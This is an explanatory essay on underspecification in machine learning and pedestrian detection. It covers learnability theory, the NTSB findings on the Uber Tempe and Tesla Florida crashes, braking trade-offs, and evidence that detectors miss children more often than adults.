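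Retrained models do not always get the same score on the ordinary test. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) fine-tuned language models with five seeds and found that accuracy on COPA, a standard reasoning test, had a variance of 12.83, or a standard deviation of about 3.6 points. With differences that large, the ordinary test would expose some of the bad copies, but comparisons between single training runs would also be unreliable. Simulations in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) show that variation between seeds raises the evidence needed to call one medical-imaging model better than another.

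Models can make the same prediction for different reasons. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes such models from those that disagree about an input. For example, two detectors might both find a wheelchair user on a pavement, one by recognising the person's head and shoulders and the other by relying partly on the pavement. Their predictions would differ only when the person crossed the road.

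### What theory says about positive examples

All of these training sets were finite, which leaves open whether unlimited examples would settle a concept. E. Mark Gold posed the problem in 1967 as a game. A teacher picks a concept from a known family and presents its members one at a time, in any order, so that each member eventually appears. The learner guesses the concept after every example. It sees only members, and nobody corrects its guesses. It succeeds if it makes finitely many wrong guesses and then stays with the right one.

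Gold showed that for many simple families of concepts, no learner can learn every concept in the family. For example, suppose the postures a person can adopt are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and the family contains "postures 1 to $n$" for every $n$, as well as "every posture". Suppose also that a learner can learn each concept of the form "postures 1 to $n$". The teacher repeats posture 1 until the learner guesses "posture 1 only", then adds posture 2 and continues until it guesses "postures 1 to 2", and so on. The learner must reach each guess, because the examples so far are exactly what it would see if that guess were true. The full sequence therefore includes every posture, but the learner never settles on "every posture".

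In 1980 Dana Angluin identified the families for which learning is possible. Each concept $L$ in the family needs a tell-tale, a finite set $T$ of its members such that no other concept $L'$ in the family satisfies

$$T \subseteq L' \subsetneq L$$

Once the learner has seen $T$, it can guess $L$ without risking that a narrower concept is the true one. The concept "postures 1 to 5" has the tell-tale $\{5\}$, because every concept in the family that contains posture 5 also contains the four below it. "Every posture" has no tell-tale, because any finite set of postures has a highest number $n$ and so fits inside the narrower concept "postures 1 to $n$". Even when tell-tales exist, the learner needs a procedure for finding them, as *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) points out.

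Negative examples change the result. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) considers a program that checks a language model's output for false statements. It proves that if the program learns only from true statements, the task is as hard as Gold's problem and therefore impossible for most families. If the program also gets labelled false statements, it can succeed for every countable family. In the posture example, the learner can guess "every posture" until the teacher marks one as outside the concept, and then guess every posture below the lowest one marked.

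A pedestrian detector gets enormous numbers of negative examples from the background, but the theorem assumes that every non-member eventually appears with a label. If the concept is "postures 1 to 5" and the only negatives have numbers above 1,000, every limit from 5 to 1,000 still fits. Lamp posts and parked cars are remote negatives like these. The bracket classifiers had about half a million negative examples, but none had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so none helped to separate counting from nesting.

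Better negative examples, such as labelled mannequins, would eliminate some wrong rules, but not a rule whose only errors are missed pedestrians. The rule "upright human being" is narrower than the target concept, so it correctly rejects every negative example, including mannequins, statues and lamp posts. Only a positive example of someone who isn't upright can show that the rule is wrong, which is a strong point in favour of the researchers who want more data.

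Gold's theorem is therefore an imperfect guide to detectors. It concerns the risk of guessing too broadly, but a detector can kill pedestrians by guessing too narrowly. It also assumes that every kind of positive example eventually appears. Nor does the theorem strictly apply to a real network. A network with a fixed number of weights, each stored to a fixed precision, can represent only finitely many rules, and *Generation from Noisy Examples* (2025) notes that every finite family is learnable in Gold's sense. This may not help in practice, because learning "in the limit" may mean waiting until someone has filmed every posture. Even in research on how children acquire language, where the theorem has been most influential, Johnson (2004) reports that views differ about what it shows.

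Producing examples is easier than recognising them. According to *Why Code, Why Now* (2026), a program that writes code doesn't need the complete grammar of Python, only the ability to keep producing valid programs. It can do this using constructions it has seen often. A detector used on the street can't choose its inputs, so it also has to classify things it has rarely seen.

### Making a learner notice the ambiguity

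When several rules fit the examples equally well, a learner could report the tie instead of silently picking one. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) similarly relaxes Gold's game by letting the learner guess a short list, which counts as correct if the target is on it. Engineers can roughly detect ties by training several models and checking where they disagree.

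This works only if the models differ, and new seeds may not make them differ enough. *Finding Multiple Interpretations in Datasets* (2026) describes a method that searches for accurate models that differ as much as possible from existing ones. On METABRIC, a breast-cancer dataset, it found three models that shared no important genes with the models from ten ordinary runs. Reseeding alone would have missed these three, which supports D'Amour and colleagues' admission that their own method underestimates the number of tied models. The 2026 paper also suggests measuring underspecification by how quickly accuracy falls as the search has to find additional dissimilar models, but it does not investigate this measure.

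When two models disagree on an input, a single label for it can eliminate one of them. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) dates the use of disagreement to choose such questions to the 1980s and 1990s, and formalises the smallest stress test that separates two candidates. Testers can also use disagreement to search existing data for failures. Agreement is much weaker evidence, because both models can be wrong. For example, the two-legs and head-above-shoulders rules both miss a person lying down.

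Haghighat and colleagues try to remove disagreement by correcting outlying labels, repairing local biases with a validation set, and reconciling pairs of models that differ near a given input. This makes sense for decisions such as loans, where applicants deserve consistent treatment. But if a group is absent from the validation set, reconciliation could make the models agree for no good reason, and developers would lose the warning that the disagreement gave them.

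The proposal that the system itself ask which concept was meant comes from research on the safety of more capable AI. In *inductive ambiguity*, Yudkowsky (2015) imagines a learner that notices when several simple concepts fit its data and lets a human say which was meant. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call this task "inductive ambiguity identification". They illustrate it with an old parable about an army network that seemed to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the Soviet tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, and the network had learned to detect brightness. They want a learner that notices it has no pictures of Soviet tanks on cloudy days and asks a human about them.

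One framework that does this is "Knows What It Knows" (KWIK). The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the labels so far. If they all agree on the label for a new input, it outputs that label. If they disagree, it outputs a special symbol and a human supplies the label, which eliminates at least one hypothesis. With a finite set of $k$ hypotheses, one of which is correct, the learner needs at most $k-1$ labels from the human and never outputs a wrong one. With three candidate rules for "pedestrian", it would need at most two.

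The guarantee is hard to extend to real networks. A network with a million weights, each restricted to two values, has $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, so the bound on the number of questions is useless. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that efficient methods exist only for simple sets of hypotheses, and that the guarantee fails if none of the hypotheses is correct. A later version does not require a correct hypothesis but may need exponentially many labels. A car also has to do something while it waits for an answer, so the method seems better suited to choosing which recordings to label before deployment.

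Taylor and colleagues also propose "conservative concepts", which exclude strange borderline cases. Their example is a system that learns from 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects and must then make a screwdriver. They want an ordinary one, not a tiny one that technically qualifies and costs less. The negative examples do little to prevent this, because a system searching for the cheapest or most confidently classified object will find oddities that nobody thought to include among them. One possible definition limits the concept to cases that all plausible hypotheses classify as positive.

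People disagree about whether this problem needs separate research. A commenter on Arbital, a website for explaining and debating such ideas, argued that developers can leave it to the learning algorithm. The site's page *Conservative concept boundary* describes the idea as only one component of safety among others.

A conservative concept of "pedestrian" would be dangerous because it would leave out the wheelchair user and the man lying in the road, the cases on which plausible rules differ. A car instead needs to be conservative about "empty road", treating a patch of road as clear only if every plausible model detects nobody there. This makes the car brake more often for shadows and plastic bags, and the braking increases with each additional model.

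### Whether pre-training breaks the ties

The models in $\mathcal{F}^*_\varepsilon$ tie only on test error. Every training procedure favours some rules over others, and pretraining on a vast collection of images gives a network strong biases on a new task. If those biases usually match what people mean by "pedestrian", most ties will be broken correctly, and developers would need to worry about only a few.

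There is decent evidence for this view. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), 14 of the 15 image classifiers that did best on shifted images were vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text. The best of them reached 87%, against 79% for the best model trained on a large set of images alone. *Beyond Accuracy* concludes that something besides the quantity of data is responsible, probably the language. That is plausible for pedestrians, because a caption such as "a man asleep on the pavement" groups him with other men, whatever his outline looks like.

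However, these scores are averages, which can hide a small group that a model always misses. The experiments by D'Amour and colleagues also give the argument only partial support. Copies of BiT disagreed on 25% of ObjectNet images, half the rate for ResNet-50, but they all started from the same pre-trained weights, so they would tend to agree whether those weights were good or bad. On images with altered contrast, the BiT copies' accuracy varied more than twice as much as that of the ResNets. For BERT, the seed used in pre-training affected how much the finished models relied on stereotypes, so the preferences that are supposed to break ties also depend partly on chance. *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (2026) describes how different foundation models, the large pre-trained networks that developers build on, can encode the same input very differently.

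Pre-training probably does settle many ties well, most likely because the larger collection included labelled or captioned examples of the rare case. If so, the objection is partly a version of the view that examples were missing, except that pre-training supplied them. The objection is least reassuring for people who are scarce in both collections.

Developers who build on the same public model may all inherit any fault in how it treats such people. Retraining with new seeds would not reveal the fault, because every copy would have it. To find it, they would have to start from several differently pre-trained models and compare the results on labelled pictures of these people.

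## The view that safety must not depend on correct recognition

Collecting better examples and detecting ties between models can make recognition more reliable, but crash investigators and system-safety engineers expect it to still fail on some inputs. They ask whether the vehicle stays safe when that happens. On this view, a car should be able to slow down for something ahead without first identifying it as a wheelchair user, a mannequin or a fallen mattress.

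The best-documented case is the Tempe crash of 2018, in which an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board accepted that identifying objects is hard for any automated driving system and that a system under development will make errors. It criticised Uber for failing to prepare for those errors, writing that "such limitations should be anticipated and managed by additional layers of safety redundancy". Redundancy means several safeguards, so that a crash happens only if all of them fail together.

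### From first detection to impact

The road was dry and had working street lights, and the car, a modified Volvo XC90, was travelling at about 44 mph. It carried a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and its software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The radar detected Elaine Herzberg about 107 metres ahead, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software tracked her from then on but never labelled her a pedestrian. The NTSB reconstructed the software's labels and path predictions from the car's data.

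| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
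| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded the object's tracking history, its previously detected positions, and treated the object as new. With no earlier position from which to calculate a speed, it predicted that the woman would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough for some history to build up, the prediction was still wrong because of the assigned goal. The software predicted that she would travel along the traffic lane, as vehicles and bicycles in a lane usually do. The label "bicycle" was partly right, since she was pushing one, but it led to the same wrong path as "vehicle".

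At 1.5 seconds the software planned to steer around her on the right, the direction she was walking. Three tenths of a second later it predicted that she would be fully in the car's path, and there was no longer room to go around her.

In principle, the software could have predicted the collision from two remembered positions, without using a label. She was about 3 metres from the median kerb at 5.6 seconds before impact. At 3.9 seconds she had just entered the left through lane, which began about 6 metres out, going by the NTSB's lane widths. Continuing in a straight line at the same speed, she would have been roughly 13 metres out at impact, and the car's lane ran from about 10 to 14 metres.

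A steady "pedestrian" label might also have saved her, because the software could then have predicted her path from her observed speed, even without assigning her the goal of crossing. Keeping the tracking history was another possible fix, and it would not have required the software to recognise her.

### The braking that Uber held back

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation requiring braking harder than 7 m/s², about 0.7 g, or a jerk (the rate at which deceleration builds up) above 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when this second began.

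If the car could still avoid the collision within those limits, the software braked as hard as they allowed. If it couldn't, the software sounded an alert and started to slow the car gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe. In Tempe, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

The limit on jerk also restricted braking severely, since at 5 m/s³ the brakes take 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, a car that started braking 1.2 seconds before impact within Uber's limits would still have hit her at about 35 mph. With the 20 m/s³ limit that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have hit her at about 23 mph. A researcher quoted in the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn’t Set to Stop* estimated 24 mph, assuming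 1.3 seconds of braking.

The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. They were off because Volvo's radars used the same frequencies as Uber's, and because the brake module could not prioritise between commands from two systems. Uber's one-second suppression was a separate decision, which the NTSB's final report attributed to concern about false alarms. Early coverage, including a report in Fortune (2018), confused the two by saying that Uber disabled Volvo's braking to avoid erratic behaviour.

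Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. This result is probably somewhat optimistic. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and the car was travelling at between 43 and 44 mph when the simulated braking began, slightly above the 43 mph limit Volvo specified for pedestrian braking. However, when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before impact.

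### The operator as a safeguard

Uber relied mainly on the operator in the driver's seat to handle emergencies. She was streaming a television programme on her phone, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She once looked down for 26.5 seconds on the road where the crash happened. She looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start braking in time to prevent the crash.

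The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system. It found that Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited the pedestrian, who had taken methamphetamine and was crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

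The investigators treated the operator's distraction as a predictable effect of how Uber ran its tests, not as an excuse for the software. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Research on aviation, shipping and industrial control has found that people monitor automation poorly and are worse at noticing its failures when those are rare. A human backup therefore becomes less dependable as the detector improves. Uber had also cut the crew from two people to one about five months before the crash, and its supervisors seldom reviewed video from the cameras pointed at operators.

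### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It put two people in each car and added a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. The new software kept an object's tracking history when its label changed and could treat pedestrians as intending to cross outside a crosswalk. Uber also removed the one-second suppression and let the car brake hard to make a crash less severe. It moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on.

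The NTSB concluded that reactivating Volvo's systems reduced the risk of testing. In letters sent in December 2019, it asked Uber to finish setting up a formal safety management system and asked the federal regulator to require a safety self-assessment from anyone testing automated cars on public roads (NTSB, 2019).

Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018. The simulated car detected the pedestrian at 88 metres, predicted that she would cross and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact, early enough to prevent the collision. This is limited evidence for redundancy, because Uber had changed the recognition, the tracking and the list of goals together, and the new software correctly labelled her as a pedestrian. A more useful test would have kept the original wrong labels and changed only the tracking, to find out whether she would have survived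 without being recognised.

### Fifty thousand trips along the same route

Uber's test fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times before the crash. Its operators told investigators that they met people crossing outside crosswalks, "routinely" according to one passage of the NTSB report and "occasionally" according to another. Uber trained its operators for such encounters, using motorised dummies on a closed course. The company therefore knew that people crossed outside crosswalks, but had not designed its software to expect this.

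Driving past people evidently doesn't fill a gap by itself. Someone has to notice the case, label it and decide what the car should do. Searching the recordings for rare objects, as Jiang and colleagues propose, might have turned up more people crossing mid-block. But even if annotators had labelled every one "pedestrian", the software would still have had no crossing goal to assign to them. The prediction stage was designed without one, and more image data could not have corrected that.

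Crossing mid-block is also an input that matters more than its frequency suggests. In a statement attached to the report, NTSB vice chairman Bruce Landsberg called the crash "predictable and avoidable" and noted that over 70% of pedestrian deaths happen between intersections, away from crosswalks, and nearly 75% in darkness.

The reason the software never labelled her a pedestrian is less clear. In its account of the recorded data, the NTSB wrote that this was because she was crossing away from a crosswalk, which Uber's design did not allow for. In its analysis, the NTSB wrote that the software could identify pedestrians but lacked a goal for jaywalkers, and it attributed the wrong labels to the general difficulty of identifying objects. The second explanation fits the design better, because the software could predict a mid-block crossing for someone it had labelled a pedestrian. That ability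 would be pointless if the software never used the label away from crosswalks.

Neither account traces the error to training data, so the Tempe crash should not count as a documented case of a coverage gap in a training set. People pushing bicycles may well have been scarce among Uber's labelled examples, and a detector trained on few of them might switch between labels in just this way, but that is a guess.

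### Trucks that crossed side-on

The investigation of an earlier crash near Williston, Florida, does contain evidence about training images. On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S hit the side of a truck's trailer at 74 mph in clear weather as the truck turned across the highway. The car passed under the trailer, which sheared off the car's roof and killed the driver. The car was using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to watch the road at all times, so it is a driver-assistance system rather than an automated driving system like Uber's.

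The NTSB concluded in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) that Tesla's system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck". The collision warning and automatic braking, which Tesla had built to detect slow, stopped and braking vehicles ahead in the same lane, did not activate.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, explained why in *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017). The chip that processed the camera's images relied on a large dataset of the rear ends of vehicles, so it would not have treated the side of a trailer as a true target. The radar was also poorly suited to detecting the truck, because its designers had intended it for vehicles moving in the same direction as the car.

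The missing side views come closer to a documented coverage gap than anything the NTSB found in Tempe, but they followed from a decision about what the product was for. NHTSA surveyed a dozen manufacturers, and none had designed automatic braking for crossing traffic in any model up to 2016. In track tests, the Tesla and a comparable Mercedes avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither responded effectively to a target crossing its path. NHTSA found no defect because the system had performed as designed. Adding side views to the dataset would probably not have been enough to make the car brake, because the radar also had to agree with the camera.

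Tesla's system had a fallback for objects it could not classify. When adaptive cruise control was on, the car could brake for an unclassified object in its path if both the camera and the radar detected it. The NTSB found no sign in the recorded data that the system had detected the truck as a moving hazard or as a stationary object, so the fallback had no detected object to brake for.

A very similar crash followed in Delray Beach, Florida, on 1 March 2019. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, a Model 3 travelling at 69 mph hit a trailer that was crossing the highway at about 11 mph. The car also lost its roof under the trailer, and its driver died. Insurance Journal's *Tesla, Drivers, Regulators All to Blame for Fatal Crash, Says Safety Board* (2020) reports that Tesla told investigators it had not designed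 the car's collision warning and emergency braking to activate for crossing traffic or to prevent crashes at high speed. Tesla also said that Autopilot's camera software had failed to detect and track the truck reliably as it crossed.

David Friedman, vice president of advocacy at Consumer Reports, had argued in the organisation's *As NTSB Again Links Death to Autopilot, Tesla Must Act Now* that Autopilot either could not see the truck or could not react to it safely. Tesla's explanation suggests that both were partly true. The unsteady tracking makes the Delray Beach crash more like the one in Tempe than the one in Williston, where the car recorded no detection of the truck.

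As in Tempe, the human safeguard failed in both Florida crashes. The Williston driver used Autopilot for 37 minutes of his last trip, and the car detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. The Delray Beach driver switched on automatic steering about ten seconds before the crash, and the car detected no hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds, which Tesla said was too short to trigger a warning. In each case the NTSB gave the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention as the probable cause, and Autopilot's design as a contributing factor.

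After Williston, the NTSB recommended that manufacturers enforce the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions a system is meant for. Tesla's manual told drivers to use automatic steering only on highways with entry and exit ramps, but the software let them use it elsewhere. At Delray Beach, Autopilot was running on a road with about 34 intersections and private driveways in five miles, according to Engadget's *NTSB criticizes Tesla Autopilot design in Model 3 crash report* (2020). The NTSB listed Tesla's failure to limit the system's use as a contributing factor, along with NHTSA's failure to develop a way to check that manufacturers set such limits.

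Restricting where a system can operate protects people from a gap without closing it. This is sensible for crossing trucks, since many roads have no cross traffic. It helps much less with pedestrians, because a car that drives in cities can't avoid every street where it might meet a child or a wheelchair user.

### False alarms and missed hazards

A car that brakes hard for every unidentified object will often brake unnecessarily, and Uber introduced its one-second suppression to prevent this. The NTSB conceded that briefly suppressing a planned manoeuvre could be reasonable in a system under development. It objected more strongly to combining that delay with not braking when a crash was already unavoidable. NHTSA also quotes a 2011 research report that gave the risk of false activation as one reason not to expect automatic braking for crossing traffic in the near future.

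Requiring two sensors to agree, as Tesla did, reduces false alarms but increases misses. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 10% of real hazards and each report a hazard in one empty scene out of 1,000, with independent errors. If the car brakes only when both report a hazard, it brakes needlessly in one empty scene in a million but misses 19% of real hazards. If it brakes when either reports a hazard, it misses only 1% but brakes needlessly in about two empty scenes in 1,000. A car that passed through 1,000 empty scenes a day would then brake hard needlessly about twice a day.

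Needless braking can also injure people, particularly when another car is following closely. Uber recorded 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its test cars in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed unexpected braking.

A simple rule weighs the two kinds of error. Let $p$ be the probability that the object ahead is a real hazard, $C_m$ the cost of failing to brake for a hazard and $C_f$ the cost of braking for nothing. Braking has the lower expected cost when

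$$p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}$$

If hitting a person is 1,000 times as bad as a needless emergency stop, the car should brake whenever the probability $p$ that it would otherwise hit a person exceeds about 0.1%. When an unidentified object is moving into the car's lane, $p$ is well above that threshold.

The rule depends on the estimate of $p$, which a coverage gap can make badly wrong. A detector that has learned to treat people lying down as background may give such a person a confidence close to zero, and the car would drive on even with a very cautious threshold. In tests, ALFNet missed some people even with no threshold. The estimate should therefore draw on evidence that doesn't depend on the label, such as a lidar return from something solid.

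A car can also slow gently instead of braking fully or not at all. In Tempe, the label had already changed twice by 3.9 seconds before impact, a sign that the software was not classifying the object reliably. If the car had begun to slow at a gentle 2 m/s² then, about 74 metres from the point of impact, it would have arrived about a second later and at about 23 mph. The pedestrian would have walked more than a metre further by then and might have been clear of the car. Slowing gently for every object with an unstable label would make journeys longer and more irritating, but a following driver can cope with it far more easily than with an emergency stop.

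Lower speed makes the trade-off easier still. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the suppression, but it was testing at no more than 25 mph, so the result may not hold at the 45 mph it had allowed in Tempe. A car braking at 7 m/s² needs about 9 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 29 metres from 45 mph, ignoring the time the brakes take to reach that rate. The slower car can therefore get much closer to an unidentified object, and collect more evidence about it, before it has to decide whether to brake.

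### Backups that share a weakness

Adding safeguards helps only if they tend to fail on different inputs. The probability that a main system $A$ and its backup $B$ both fail is

$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ fail}) = P(A \text{ fails}) \times P(B \text{ fails} \mid A \text{ fails})$$

Suppose that a main system and its backup each miss 10% of wheelchair users. If their misses are independent, both miss 1% of them. But if the developers trained both on similar street images, the backup might miss 80% of those the main system misses, so both would miss 8%. An engineer who assumed that the misses were independent would then underestimate the risk by a factor of eight.

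Volvo's emergency braking, the safeguard that the NTSB most clearly wanted back, also depended on recognition. In Volvo's simulation, the system had to detect the pedestrian and classify her as being on a collision path before it could brake. It would have been a useful second check because a different company had developed it, but it might have failed on an unusual pedestrian for the same reason as Uber's software. The strict form of the view that safety must not depend on correct recognition requires at least one layer that responds to an object's position and movement, whatever its label.

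In Tempe, such a layer could have used the car's sensor data, which registered something in the road for more than five seconds. At Williston, the car recorded no detection of the truck, so the layer would have needed other sensors or a different way of using the raw signals. Designing a car to handle wrong labels is therefore easier than designing one to handle a complete failure to detect an object. Such failures are a particular problem for cars that rely on cameras alone, because if an image network misses a person, the rest of the system may have no sign that anything is there.

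## Are children and darker-skinned people missed more often?

In studies of age, detectors have consistently missed children more often than adults. The evidence on skin tone is much weaker than its publicity suggests, and in one case the researchers' own revision removed the gap they had first reported. To make these comparisons, researchers label the people in street images by age or skin tone, run detectors on the images and compare how often each group is missed. A crash investigation can't show such differences because it explains only how one system failed to respond to one person or vehicle.

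### Skin tone and loosely fitting boxes

In 2019 Wilson and colleagues compared lighter-skinned and darker-skinned pedestrians in BDD100K, a set of driving images from New York and the San Francisco area. They classified skin using the Fitzpatrick scale, a medical measure of how skin reacts to sunlight, with types 1 to 3 as lighter and 4 to 6 as darker. Labels for small images of people were inconsistent, so they kept only boxes of at least 10,000 pixels. A box of that area with CityPersons proportions would hold a person about 156 pixels tall. The validation images contained 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people at least this large.

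They measured average precision, which summarises how many people a detector finds and how many of its boxes are correct across all confidence thresholds. The score depends on how closely a box must fit a person to count as correct. The table gives averages for eight public detectors trained on MS COCO, a general collection of labelled photographs, at the usual 50% overlap and at a stricter 75%.

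| BDD100K images tested | Lighter, 50% overlap | Darker, 50% overlap | Lighter, 75% overlap | Darker, 75% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation set | 92.0 | 91.4 | 67.1 | 55.9 |
| Validation set, unobstructed people only | 94.9 | 94.8 | 74.6 | 62.1 |
| Training set | 90.7 | 93.2 | 62.0 | 62.2 |
| Training set, unobstructed people only | 94.6 | 95.1 | 68.6 | 65.1 |

On the validation set, the gap between lighter- and darker-skinned people is 11.2 points at 75% overlap and 0.6 points at 50%. The detectors found darker-skinned people about as well as lighter-skinned people but drew less accurate boxes around them. A car can still use a less accurate box to detect that someone is there, but the box may give the person's position inaccurately.

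Labelling rules may explain some of the looseness. BDD100K boxes often include an umbrella or suitcase the person is carrying, and COCO boxes generally don't, so a COCO-trained detector can fail the stricter test even when its box follows COCO's rules. The same network had a gap of 9.5 points when trained on COCO and 6.3 points when trained on BDD100K.

Wilson and colleagues checked several other explanations. They used a size cutoff to exclude small, distant people but did not match the two groups for size above it. When they removed partly hidden people, the gap at 75% overlap grew slightly. In daylight, the BDD100K-trained detector scored 63.9 for lighter-skinned people and 58.4 for darker-skinned people, so night-time darkness wasn't the whole explanation. At night the order reversed, to 41.7 and 53.2, but only 15 of the night-time pedestrians had darker skin, so that result is too uncertain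 to mean much.

The researchers also tested whether the detector scored lower on darker-skinned people because their smaller number gave them less influence on the training loss. They retrained it with each darker-skinned person counting 2, 3, 5 or 10 times as much in the stage that classifies people and fits boxes. With a weight of 3, the score at 75% overlap rose from 53.5 to 58.3 for darker-skinned people and from 59.8 to 63.4 for lighter-skinned people. The gap narrowed from 6.3 to 5.1 points, a small change given that scores for the darker-skinned group varied between training runs by a standard deviation of up to 3.3 points. Reweighting therefore did little to close the gap, though it may have improved detection for both groups. One possible reason for the shared improvement is that all the people with skin-tone labels were large in the image, so extra weight on any of them taught the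 detector more about large figures.

In the appendix, Wilson and colleagues also tested the COCO-trained detectors on BDD100K's training images, which the detectors had never seen. This larger test included 2,724 lighter-skinned and 789 darker-skinned people, and the gap "did not seem to persist". At 50% overlap, the detectors did 2.5 points better on darker-skinned people. A gap of 3.5 points appeared at 75% overlap once partly hidden people were removed, but it was less than a third of the corresponding gap on the validation set. The main text nevertheless says that the behaviour persists on the training set. The larger sample deserves more weight, and it gives little reason to think these detectors overlook darker-skinned people more often.

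### Children in an older benchmark

Brandão examined age and gender in the same year, using the 589 pedestrians he had labelled in INRIA, the French photograph collection. He calculated separate miss rates for children and adults from the published results of 33 detection methods. The 24 best methods, which had miss rates below 30%, all missed children more often than adults. The gap averaged about 7 percentage points for these methods and 4 points for all 33.

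Most of the 33 methods were older techniques that neural networks have since replaced. The two neural networks had a larger average gap, 11 points, and missed children almost twice as often as adults. Two methods are too few to show that neural networks are worse for children, but the result gives no reason to expect that newer technology removes the problem.

The agreement among 24 methods is also weaker evidence than it seems, because every method was tested on the same children, and there were only about 41 of them (7% of 589 people). A few children in awkward positions could have made all the methods look biased. Brandão's significance test (p = 0.043) compared the scores of different methods, so it doesn't show whether a new set of children would produce the same gap. Miss rates were about 1 point higher for women than for men, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.270).

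### Eight detectors and 591 children

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison using neural networks and many more people. Their study has several versions, and the figures here come from the revised ones, including *Unveiling the Blind Spots* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023). The team tested eight detectors on 8,311 images from CityPersons, BDD100K and the day and night sets of EuroCity Persons. Two annotators independently judged age and gender from appearance, and an arbitrator helped settle disagreements. They labelled only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing blocking the view.

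Four of the detectors were general-purpose models that recognise many kinds of object. The other four were designed specifically to detect pedestrians. The table gives the percentage of people each one missed.

| Detector | Type | Adults | Children | Lighter-skinned | Darker-skinned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | General | 12.64 | 42.47 | 5.21 | 3.80 |
| RetinaNet | General | 14.36 | 44.33 | 8.33 | 4.44 |
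| Faster R-CNN | General | 5.24 | 26.06 | 5.91 | 3.30 |
| Cascade R-CNN | General | 5.12 | 26.57 | 5.21 | 3.04 |
| ALFNet | Pedestrian | 36.62 | 53.47 | 42.55 | 43.98 |
| CSP | Pedestrian | 37.74 | 50.42 | 61.38 | 64.77 |
| MGAN | Pedestrian | 33.58 | 46.53 | 52.94 | 54.88 |
| PRNet | Pedestrian | 44.69 | 61.25 | 59.65 | 59.44 |
| Average | | 23.75 | 43.89 | 30.15 | 29.71 |

On average, the detectors missed 43.89% of the 591 children and 23.75% of the 19,524 adults, a gap of 20.14 points. Every detector missed children more often on every dataset, and the difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. The 32 results are not independent, because all eight detectors were tested on the same images. But the gap is far larger than the one Brandão found, and it appears in all four datasets, which come from two continents.

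The detectors that missed the fewest people had the largest relative gaps. Cascade R-CNN missed children about five times as often as adults, whereas PRNet missed them only 1.4 times as often because it also missed 45% of adults. Cascade R-CNN is still safer for children, since its miss rate for them is less than half of PRNet's. Miss rates don't count false positives, so some of this difference could come from how many boxes each detector produces. A company that chose the detector with the smallest gap would pick CSP, which missed half of the children.

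The detectors missed a larger share of both adults and children at night. The average miss rate rose from 18.80% to 37.72% for adults and from 41.25% to 63.20% for children, which widened the gap from 22.45 to 25.48 percentage points. But the ratio of the children's miss rate to the adults' fell from 2.2 to 1.7. The percentages imply that only 71 of the children appeared in night-time images, so chance could account for the three-point change in the gap.

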